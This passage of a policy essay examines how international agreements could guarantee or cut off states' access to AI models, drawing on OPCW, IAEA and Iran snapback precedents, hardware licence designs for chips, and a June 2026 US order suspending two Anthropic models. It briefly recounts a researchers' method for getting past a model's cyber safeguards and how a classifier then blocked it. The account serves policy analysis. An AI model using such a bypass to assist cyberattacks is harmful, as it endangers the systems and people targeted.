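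A body ruling on AI misuse could avoid some of these delays. Before any case arises, the agreement could give it the power to investigate and name the culprit. With hosted access, much of the evidence would already be in logs. The body would still face an uncooperative defendant and governments that prefer to negotiate.

The penalty was also mild, since losing its vote didn't deprive Syria's air force of anything it needed. The measure most like a cutoff came on 30 November 2023, more than six years after the attacks, when the member states decided to restrict transfers of chemicals to Syria (OPCW, 2023).

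Restoring Syria's rights caused a different problem, because a new government inherited the conditions set for the old one. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete every measure on the list before it got its rights back. The Assad government fell in December 2024, and its successor opened sites and records to inspectors. The remaining task was huge, since the old government had declared 26 locations and the OPCW suspected about 100 more, according to DW. In November 2025 the member states let the Executive Council restore the rights on the basis of progress made. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) states that this sets no precedent. The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* notes that 19 of 26 outstanding issues were still unresolved.

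Relaxing the condition was sensible, because insisting on full completion would have punished a cooperative government for its predecessor's secrets. But the change took 19 months, and a country whose hospitals need an AI model could not wait that long. An access agreement should let the body revise the conditions itself if the offender's government changes.

### Who holds access during the case

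When a ruling takes years, the interim arrangements may matter more to the parties than the ruling does. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan has a strict rule on such arrangements. The IAEA's Board approved the bank on 3 December 2010 to give countries an alternative to making their own nuclear fuel (World Nuclear News, *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, 2010), which is close to the bargain behind an access guarantee. The IAEA owns the bank, which can hold up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium (World Nuclear News, *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*).

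The IAEA lets a state draw on the bank if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant and the state can't buy fuel elsewhere. The state must have a comprehensive inspection agreement, and the Agency's latest report must have found no diversion of the state's declared material. The Board must also not be considering any issue about the state's safeguards. The Director General decides whether a request meets these criteria, so the Board doesn't have to vote during a supply crisis.

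An open case is thus enough to exclude a state, even if the Board later finds no violation. If the bank had existed at the time, South Korea and Egypt could not have used it while the Board was considering their cases. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2012), an association of exporting countries, applies a similar rule to technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. Its members should not supply it to a country while the Board is considering an IAEA report that the country has breached its safeguards agreement.

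These rules stop new supplies but don't switch off a reactor that is already running. An AI agreement could work the same way. During a case, the recipient would keep the models it already uses but would not get the next one, with little disruption to its hospitals. But a provider could file a complaint just to withhold a new model, so the freeze should end after a few months if the body hasn't ruled.

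Some proposals would make the recipient qualify before it gets access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes letting a state import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified its rules for AI. This would be easy to enforce, because many of the steps in making such chips have only one to three companies that can do them. Nuclear export controls are harder to enforce, because each controlled product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But with so few suppliers, a state that the agency wrongly refused to certify would have almost nowhere else to buy chips.

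An AI equivalent of a nuclear fuel bank might reduce the harm from losing access. The neutral body could keep a copy of an older model, with the computing power to run it, for recipients that lose access through no fault of their own. The body would not need the provider's cooperation in a crisis. The reserve would cost more to maintain than stored uranium, though, because models go out of date and the body would have to protect the weights from theft.

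### Snapback and the problem of deadlock

If the body can't decide, the agreement needs a default. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had an unusual one. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions, but Western governments worried that if it cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions in the Security Council.

The negotiators therefore had the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, not on whether to restore sanctions. The Council adopted this mechanism, known as snapback, as part of Resolution 2231. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously failing to keep it, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned automatically. Russia and China could veto new penalties, but they couldn't force the Council to extend the relief.

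Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. They offered a delay if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to continue sanctions relief got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for more time failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

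The mechanism worked as its designers intended, but nobody had to rule on whether Iran had broken the deal or had an excuse. Iran could argue that it had one, because the United States had left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Britain and France were both accusers and judges, since either could have vetoed continued sanctions relief. The three governments also used the trigger to ask for new talks between Iran and the United States, which the deal had never required. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

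A snapback clause in an access guarantee would end access 30 days after a complaint unless the body voted to continue it, so the recipient's allies couldn't preserve access by stalling. But a provider with a veto could end access over a dispute about fishing rights by filing a complaint and blocking the vote, so the guarantee would assure the recipient of only 30 days' notice. If access instead continued unless the body voted to end it, the recipient's allies could keep the intelligence service supplied for years.

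It is better to make deadlock unlikely, so that the default rarely matters. The IAEA's Board decides most matters by simple majority, and it ruled against Iran and Syria despite opposition. An AI body should give nobody a veto, have an odd number of judges, and let an outside authority fill any seat that a party leaves empty.

### An American agency as judge

Governments could also rely on a national agency. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposed one in July, after the June order had kept two Anthropic models offline for most of the month. The order came within about a day of a report by Amazon security researchers, and Amazon's chief executive had passed their findings to the Treasury secretary. According to Anthropic, the letter with the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic was already in a public dispute with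 the Pentagon, and some people suspected retaliation. Rasser thought the government needed a proper procedure even if its technical case was sound.

Congress would create an independent agency to review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. For an acute threat, the agency could issue a temporary order after a 72-hour emergency review. Independent experts would check the claim, and the agency would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, courts could review the result, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The agency's leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, and Congress would fund it so that it didn't depend on industry fees.

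The procedure might not have restored the two models any sooner. Public access to one of them, Fable 5, returned after 18 days, within Rasser's 30-day limit. The procedure could still have improved the government's response during those days, because the agency could have required a patch and extra monitoring for a narrow flaw instead of a worldwide shutdown.

Rasser answers doubts about the 72 hours by saying that the agency would check one specific claim against tests it had already run on the model. This makes sense for a faulty safeguard, because engineers can reproduce the fault in a laboratory. It doesn't help much with an accusation against a recipient, because earlier tests of the model won't show who broke into a water utility.

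The agency would also need many more staff. Rasser would build it around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, which has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls its funding precarious. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques a framework under which a developer may release its model if the centre doesn't finish testing in time. The testing requirement then works only as far as the centre can keep up. Under Rasser's rule, an overworked agency would similarly let justified restrictions lapse.

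An agency like this could be reasonably neutral between the US government and an American company, but it is harder to call neutral between the United States and a foreign recipient. American officials would appoint its leaders, some of its staff would come from the National Security Agency, and the proposal gives recipients no right to bring a case. The agency would still constrain Washington somewhat, because independent experts would have to confirm any flaw in the model. A president who wanted to cut off a country over fishing rights could not easily invent a flaw. But the president might use sanctions law instead, unless Congress prevented that too.

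Rasser hoped that allies would join through mutual recognition, under which each country accepts the others' security reviews. It would start with the ten members of an existing network of AI testing bodies and might add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Common test standards would come next, and aligned export controls much later. Allies would learn more about the models they depend on and spare their companies duplicate reviews. But they would not get a vote on whether Washington cuts them off, which is what a recipient most needs. To serve as a neutral body, the agency would have to let recipients bring complaints to a panel that includes foreign judges. Congress may refuse to allow that in matters of national security.

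### Evidence that nobody wants to show

The provider's best evidence may come from spying. If its intelligence service watched the break-in from inside the recipient's network, it won't want to reveal how it got there. The IAEA also had to weigh secret evidence in the case of Syria's reactor. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) reported that the Director General, Yukiya Amano, evaluated American intelligence and found public data that seemed to confirm it before agreeing with the conclusion. For a cyberattack, the provider's logs and the victim's machines could sometimes provide similar confirmation.

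If they don't, the judges could examine the secret material in private, with a security-cleared advocate arguing for the recipient. British courts use such advocates in some national security cases. But once the advocate has seen the evidence, the rules largely prevent them from discussing it with the recipient, so they can't ask who was using the account that night. The judges also need clearance, and a government that can withdraw it has some power over them.

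Secret evidence should therefore carry less weight as the penalty gets heavier. It might justify blocking hacking tasks for a few weeks. For a full cutoff, the provider should have to reveal enough for the recipient to answer the charge, or settle for the lighter restriction. This rule would benefit some guilty recipients, but without it a provider could end access using evidence the recipient never had a chance to contest.

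### A suspension that ends unless the body confirms it

The model can find a flaw in a pump controller in minutes, and the intelligence service may exploit it the same day. Each of the three rulings on Iran and Syria took at least three years, and even Rasser's emergency review would last three days before any order took effect. If the provider always had to wait for a ruling, the service could keep using the model throughout the attack.

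The emergency restriction from the ladder of penalties could fill this gap if the body worked to a strict timetable. The provider could block the suspected accounts, or one dangerous capability, as soon as it had serious evidence. It would have to send that evidence to the body within 72 hours. Access would return automatically unless the body confirmed the suspension by the seventh day, on a fairly low standard of proof. A confirmed suspension could last another 30 days while the body prepared its full ruling, and a national cutoff would always have to wait for that ruling.

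This greatly weakens the threat over fishing rights. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each day of suspension does the recipient 1 unit of harm and the fishing rights are worth 20 units. The recipient would give up the rights to avoid losing access for a year, but not to avoid losing it for a week. The provider could get around this by ordering a new week-long suspension every month, which would take away 84 days of access a year. The agreement should forbid a second suspension on the same evidence and raise the penalty each time the body refuses to confirm one. Essential services should be exempt, because even two days without a tax system could be very damaging if the provider timed them to hit the filing deadline.

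The agreement also has to define what counts as serious evidence of an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that there was still no settled definition of a "critical" incident four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents. If the agreement listed examples, such as requests that match an intrusion already under way, the body could apply them in its first week.

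If the body fails to act in time, access returns, and misuse may resume. Restoring access is the right default for a short suspension, because the provider chose when to start it and would otherwise benefit from every delay. But the body then needs judges on call at all hours. Like any cutoff, a suspension also cannot take back answers that the intelligence service has already saved.

The automatic return of access also depends on the provider when the model runs on the provider's machines. If the provider keeps the accounts closed after the seventh day, the body can award compensation but can't reopen them. The deadline would bind the provider more firmly if the recipient held the chips and the chips accepted only orders that the body had also signed.

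## Licences that lapse unless they are renewed

An operating licence lets a provider stop chips in the recipient's own building without sending a shutdown order, which the recipient could block by disconnecting the chips. The licence is a signed digital permission, valid for a set time or amount of computing. A chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid licence and slows or stops when the licence runs out, so the provider can end access by declining to sign the next one. The same mechanism can restrain the provider if the chip also accepts a neutral body's signature, because that body can then keep the hospitals' machines running after the provider has refused to renew.

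### From firmware to security blocks

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into three parts: a licence that states how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttling action that limits the chip when the count reaches the allowance. An operating licence differs from an export licence, which is a government's approval to ship the chip.

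*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) puts all three parts into firmware, the basic software that a chip loads when it starts. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. On starting, the chip checks its memory for a licence that carries the regulator's signature, matches the chip's identity number and has a higher serial number than the last one used. It records the serial number, so that the licence works only once, and adds the allowance to a counter that falls with every tick. When the counter reaches zero, the chip halts until it has another valid licence.

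Petrie's sample licence allowed 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days. The chip needs no internet connection. The owner of an isolated data centre could email the chips' identity numbers to the regulator and load the licences by hand.

Firmware running on ordinary chips gives limited protection against someone with physical access to them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore spreads the licence check across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, inside each chip. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. The block generates a random number, the chip's owner sends it to whoever authorises the chip, and the authoriser returns a licence that works only with that number. The licence adds to the number of operations the block will allow,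 and the block stops its share of the work when that allowance runs out. Petrie calls this a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip around them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100.

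In the 2025 design, the allowance in each block returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A hospital with 80 days left on its licence would lose them all in a power cut and need a new signature before it could read another scan. In the 2024 design, a power cut also wipes out the rest of the current licence, but the chip could store several unused licences and start on the next. Recipients should insist on a similar reserve.

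### What exists so far

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rates each on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. It rates built-in off-switches as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Licensing built on the security features of current chips is closer to deployment, but making it withstand a state that has the chips in its own data centres would take more research.

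Companies already sell something similar for ordinary processors. Intel On Demand, for example, keeps certain features locked until the customer buys a licence. Ansari compared it with a scheme described by RAND, an American research organisation, in which an AI chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. That would almost stop a tax office from running a large model. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) treats a complete shutdown as too drastic, partly because it disrupts other work on the same system, and looks for ways to slow only the AI work. That approach would suit graded penalties better, but it too is at the research stage.

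Ansari cited an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full metering on the chip, and another 4 years for the technology to spread widely enough. An agreement signed at the end of 2026 could therefore hardly rely on such chips before mid-2028, and they might not be widespread until between 2032 and 2034.

Meanwhile, American policy has concentrated on finding out where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way of tracking them, such as inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A House committee advanced the bill in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), and in November it might still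 have been included in the Senate's defence bill. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

A location check doesn't stop a chip from working. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of that name, quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch. But Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the bill would also have the Commerce Department assess further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch. A recipient might reasonably see location checks as a first step towards licensing, since a provider that knows where each chip is has much of what it needs to decide which ones to license.

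### The size of a 90-day quota

If the licence counts operations, the provider has to decide how many to allow. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and works at 40% of that rate on average, performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹

operations in 90 days, where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. That is the size of its 90-day quota.

The quota lasts 90 days only at that rate of use. If an epidemic doubled the hospitals' work, their chips would stop after 45 days. If the intelligence service ran its chips at a quarter of the usual rate, the quota would last 360 days, nine months longer than the provider expected. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes licences that contain both a budget and an expiry date. The date would prevent the intelligence service from stretching its quota, but the chip would need a clock that its owner can't turn back. The hospitals would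 still need a larger budget or a way to top it up in an emergency.

A quota also limits only how much work the chip does, not what the work is for. Ansari noted that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. About 3,200 of these quotas add up to that number. A recipient with enough licensed chips for its tax office might therefore use them to train a forbidden model instead. O'Gara and colleagues listed other quantities that a meter could count, such as the data passing between chips, since large training runs move a lot of it. But running a large model across several chips also moves data between them, so a limit would restrict some legitimate work. And finding the flaws in a water utility's pumps may take so few operations that no workable quota would prevent it.

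### Forty-five days for each side

Suppose the provider discovers the break-in at a random moment during a 90-day term and can stop the chips only by letting the licence lapse. The intelligence service can keep using the model for another 45 days, on average. Suppose instead that the recipient has done nothing wrong, but the provider decides at a random moment to refuse renewal over the fishing rights and announces it at once. The recipient has the same 45 days, on average, to prepare.

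| Length of term | Average time left when the provider decides | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | About 52 |
| 30 days | 15 days | About 12 |
| 90 days | 45 days | About 4 |
| 1 year | About 6 months | 1 |

The time left is half the term whether the recipient is innocent or guilty, so a longer term gives both the same extra time. With weekly licences, misuse would end in half a week, but no hospital could replace its systems that quickly. With yearly licences, the hospital might have time to move to other machines, but the intelligence service would have about six more months to attack. Even a year is too short to rebuild an AI programme.

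Either side can also take advantage of the renewal schedule. An intelligence service that expects to be caught can start misusing the AI the day after a renewal and have nearly the whole 90 days to use it. A provider that wants to apply the most pressure can hide its decision until the last day, when the recipient has no time left to respond.

The agreement could prevent such an ambush by requiring early renewal. Every 45 days, the provider would issue a licence valid for 90 days from issue. An innocent recipient would then always have at least 45 days of access in reserve, and 67.5 on average. But misuse could continue for just as long, so the recipient's added security would leave the neighbour with the water utility more exposed. Petrie (2024) considers such a reserve dangerous and suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. Under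 an access guarantee, the parties would need to agree on how large a reserve to allow.

They could also agree on licences of different lengths for different users, because each licence applies to a particular chip. Hospital chips might get yearly licences and the security agencies' chips weekly ones. The agencies could still use the hospitals' chips, and a meter that only counts operations would not reveal it. The longer the licences on hospital chips last, the more the provider would need inspectors to check who uses those chips.

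### Who has to sign

Designers can make the chip require renewal signatures from at least k of n governments. Access then ends if n − k + 1 of them refuse to sign. If all n must sign, any one government can cut off access alone. If one signature is enough, access ends only when every government refuses.

Suppose five signatories decide independently at each renewal, with probabilities invented for illustration. Each has a 5% chance of refusing a recipient that has behaved well and a 70% chance of refusing one that has misused the model.

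| Signatures needed | Refusals that end access | Chance that a blameless recipient loses access | Chance that a misusing recipient loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 1 | 23% | 99.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.1% | 84% |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | Almost zero | 17% |

If all five signatures are required, a recipient who misuses access almost always loses it, but a blameless recipient has a 64% chance of losing access at least once in a year of four renewals. Requiring only one signature makes access secure for everyone, including the intelligence service. A majority rule works best here because it creates the largest difference between the chance of losing access after misuse and the chance of losing it without misuse. That difference makes the threat of a cutoff effective.

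That result depends heavily on the signatories deciding independently. If three of them are allies that follow the provider's lead, the provider can still end access on its own under a majority rule. If three are friends of the recipient, the recipient will rarely lose access for misuse. If one signature is enough and the recipient holds a key, the recipient can license itself, so its access is irrevocable.

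Petrie's 2024 paper mentions a two-thirds rule, mainly as protection against key theft, and advises that chipmakers should probably not decide on licences because they have commercial interests. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to renew a licence, so that no government could disable another's chips over a private quarrel. A cutoff would then require all of those states to withhold their signatures, which might be hard to arrange, as Russia's and China's votes on Syria suggest.

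No one has built a system of this kind for AI. Ansari rated a closely related idea, shared control of large training runs, as speculative. One of the open questions Ansari listed was how to handle a signatory that doesn't respond. Under a unanimity rule, a slow government has the same effect as one that refuses. A lost key would be worse, because the chips could never run again. The 2025 paper recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

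### Three months, extended by a majority

Aarne and Petrie's most detailed signature rules are for a related problem, which is how several states could update the rules built into their chips. Each version of the chip rules would expire after a set period, for example three months. All the approvers, probably major states or blocs, would have to sign a new version, but a smaller number, such as a majority, could extend the current one. Keeping the existing rules would therefore be easier than changing them.

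Without the extension, every chip would stop working at the end of the three months if the approvers could not agree on the next version. Any approver could use the threat of a shutdown to demand concessions from the rest. Aarne and Petrie thought this danger would be greatest if one approver had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could then refuse to sign and disable everyone else's chips.

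Extensions could also let some approvers evade rules they have agreed to. Suppose all the approvers learn of a new risk and agree on stricter rules. One of them, or a small group, might secretly sign an extension of the old version as well and keep using it in some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it also makes extensions easier to block, which brings back the threat of a lockdown. With only three approvers, even a majority rule lets two of them combine against the third.

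Chips could prove which version they are running, but a government could claim that any missing chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest signing devices that number every signature, so that nobody could issue two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

A chip could revert to the permanent list of permitted uses when its licence expires, instead of locking. This would reduce the first danger without making the second worse. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each approver could then keep a full veto over chips for AI research, while chips that only run models would revert to the list. This division would suit an access guarantee well, because the recipient's hospitals would keep working through a diplomatic breakdown and nobody could use the same chips to train a forbidden model. But it depends on fallback rules that early versions of the hardware may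 not support.

### Lapse by default or renewal by default

The chip always stops unless its licence is renewed, but the people who sign the licences can either treat each renewal as a new decision or commit to renewing automatically unless someone proves a breach. Petrie's 2024 paper allows for something like automatic renewal, in which a regulator's key immediately signs requests from pre-authorised chips. A server could keep signing for the length of an agreement and stop only if the neutral body finds against the recipient.

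As with snapback, the default determines who is harmed by delay and deadlock. If licences lapse by default, the recipient is harmed, and the provider never has to accuse it of anything. In a ten-year agreement with 90-day terms, the provider could bring up the fishing rights at about 40 renewals. If licences renew by default, the harm falls on the victims of misuse instead.

The default also affects how willing the recipient is to cooperate. A state that needs a fresh approval has good reason to open its records, whereas one whose licence renews anyway may benefit from stalling the inspectors. An agreement could combine the two by making renewal automatic if the recipient had delivered specified records and admitted inspectors by a set date, and the neutral body had not found a breach. The recipient would then lose access if it stalled, but the provider could not end access simply by failing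 to respond. The two sides might still dispute whether the records were complete, but the body could settle that faster than it could determine who broke into the water utility.

Automatic renewal needs protection against whoever runs the server that issues the licences. If the server is in the provider's country, that country's government can switch it off, and every chip will stop within one licence term. Servers in several countries would help if the chips accepted a licence from any of them. But all of those countries would then have to stop issuing licences after a finding of breach, because a single country that continued could keep the intelligence service's chips running.

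Signatories may also refuse to renew a licence for reasons that have nothing to do with the recipient. Petrie (2024) suggests that regulators could delay licences broadly if a frontier model turned out to be very dangerous. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes licensing among the tools for a worldwide pause on large training runs. Such a pause may be justified, but an access guarantee would have to list it as a ground for cutoff. The parties could limit the damage by agreeing that a pause on training would leave existing models running.

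### Treaties and contracts with an end date

Governments have long put end dates in treaties. Some of these treaties lapse unless the parties renew them, and others continue unless a party ends them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and Japan took effect in 1988 with an initial term of 30 years. It has continued since 2018 without a new signature, because it remains in force unless one side gives six months' notice.

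When an operating licence expires, the machines stop, whereas a recipient whose supply treaty expires usually keeps what it has already received and can go on running its reactors or data centres while diplomats negotiate. A government can also plan its tax system around a treaty that lasts 30 years, or even ten, but not around a 90-day licence that it has no firm right to renew.

When a treaty expires, the provider no longer has to supply AI, and the recipient may train its own models again. But if a licence lapses while the treaty is in force, the recipient loses access and is still bound by its promise of restraint. The agreement should therefore state that if licences lapse without a finding of breach, the recipient's limits lapse too. The provider would then risk ending the recipient's restraint by letting licences lapse, though this threat is weak if the recipient would need years to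 rebuild its programme.

Commercial contracts also expire, but the supplier normally wants to renew them for the income. The customer can ask for an automatic extension, a long notice period or a fixed price, and can compare offers before the old contract runs out. These protections work less well when AI capacity is scarce. Operating licences would weaken them further, because even a customer that owns its chips would need renewals from whoever controls the licences.

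The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests a way to combine the two. An access guarantee could start with 90-day licences under a ten-year treaty, lengthen them as the recipient built up a record, and at the end give the hospitals' chips a licence with no expiry date. The provider would make the irrevocable promise only after watching the recipient's behaviour for a decade. To be worth much, the last licence would also have to cover replacements for worn-out chips.

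### Buyers who don't want the switch

Chips with a built-in switch may sell badly. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes this case against the Chip Security Act. It argues that the more buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more room there is for competitors who seem neutral. It names France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel as countries whose companies could benefit, even without better technology. China could also present the controls as proof that other countries need their own supply.

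CSIS supports the argument with earlier cases. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worried about US control through its software. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency backed the Clipper chip, which would have given the government access to encrypted communications, and European and Asian firms advertised the privacy of their alternatives. The comparisons are suggestive, though cost also influenced the F-35 decisions. The bill that worried CSIS mainly concerns location checks, whereas an operating licence can stop the chip, which gives buyers a much stronger reason to look elsewhere.

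Supporters reply that controls can also win customers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that with location checks, the United States could approve more exports without losing track of the chips, so that countries would buy American chips instead of Chinese ones. O'Gara and colleagues thought hardware controls might let countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries avoid wider export bans. Petrie argued in a 2024 paper that licences might also let chipmakers sell to customers the law would otherwise exclude.

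Both sides can be right, because they have different buyers in mind. A country that can't get advanced chips gains from being able to buy licensed ones, while a country that can buy unlocked chips today loses from the change and has good reason to stock up before it happens. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that hardware controls can work without covering every chip, since the uncontrolled share will shrink as long as all new AI chips have them. That reasoning fails if a major supplier keeps selling chips without the controls.

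For now, buyers have few other suppliers to turn to. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made more than 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to CSIS, and many rival designers would depend on it too. Buyers would therefore probably leave slowly, and the loss might become serious only after other countries had built up their own production.

Any such loss would also weaken the access guarantee, since a recipient with a second supplier has less to lose by misusing the model. The provider might keep more customers by sharing the keys with them or with a neutral body, so that Washington no longer had sole control of the off switch. Congress would then have to accept that it could not always shut down American chips abroad, even when it was sure it had good reason.

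## What cutoffs have been used for and how much misuse they stopped

The calculations so far used invented probabilities for how often a provider cuts off a recipient that has done nothing wrong and how often it catches one that has done something wrong. Real cases are too few to replace those figures, but they show what governments and companies have used cutoffs for and what people did after losing access.

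### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. That Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring it from letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model without a licence, whether in the United States or abroad.

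The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagreed about almost everything else. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic had refused, and export controls were a reluctant last resort. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

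Anthropic gave a much milder account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that if such a finding justified recalling a model, no leading developer could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

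Anthropic's later post added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though some of the officials involved also came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading, according to a New York Times report cited by the law professor Théodore Christakis in *The Anthropic episode*.

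### Eighteen days

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

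By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so Fable 5's users got back a slightly less useful model.

The evidence of harm from the shutdown is weak. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026)). But they had had it for only three days, so it is unlikely that any hospital already depended on it. Legion LegalTech, an American company that sells legal software, told a court that the shutdown had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, but it was asking for urgent help and had good reason to describe the harm in strong terms (The Next Web's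 *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)).

The June cutoff was therefore a mild test of the harm a wrongful cutoff does, because users lost a brand-new product and could go back to the one they had used the week before. A cutoff would do much more harm to a tax office that had relied on a single model for five years.

### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for something it could do freely before. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

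Export rules apply to technology that a company sends abroad or releases to a foreigner at home. Model weights fit that description fairly well, but a person who uses Fable 5 through an account receives only the model's replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a reply is probably not a release of the model's technology, since the same department has classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

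Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to release, because a rival can train a copy of it on enough of its replies. The essay responds that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code. The essay also describes as odd that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, while the ban applied to Canadians and Danes too.

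Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and called the legal authority plausible. Some replies might count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained the information needed to carry out a cyberattack. But that would support a ban only on those replies. To ban all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous replies. Rozenshtein also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The House thought this necessary because the controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software.

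No court settled the question. Legion sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm. The suit came 11 days into an 18-day cutoff, so even a fast court would have struggled to rule before the cutoff ended. The government could therefore send a similar letter again, and the recipient would have no ruling to cite against it. A member of Congress had also written to Lutnick on 18 June to ask about this new use of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

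### Coercion or a clumsy safety measure

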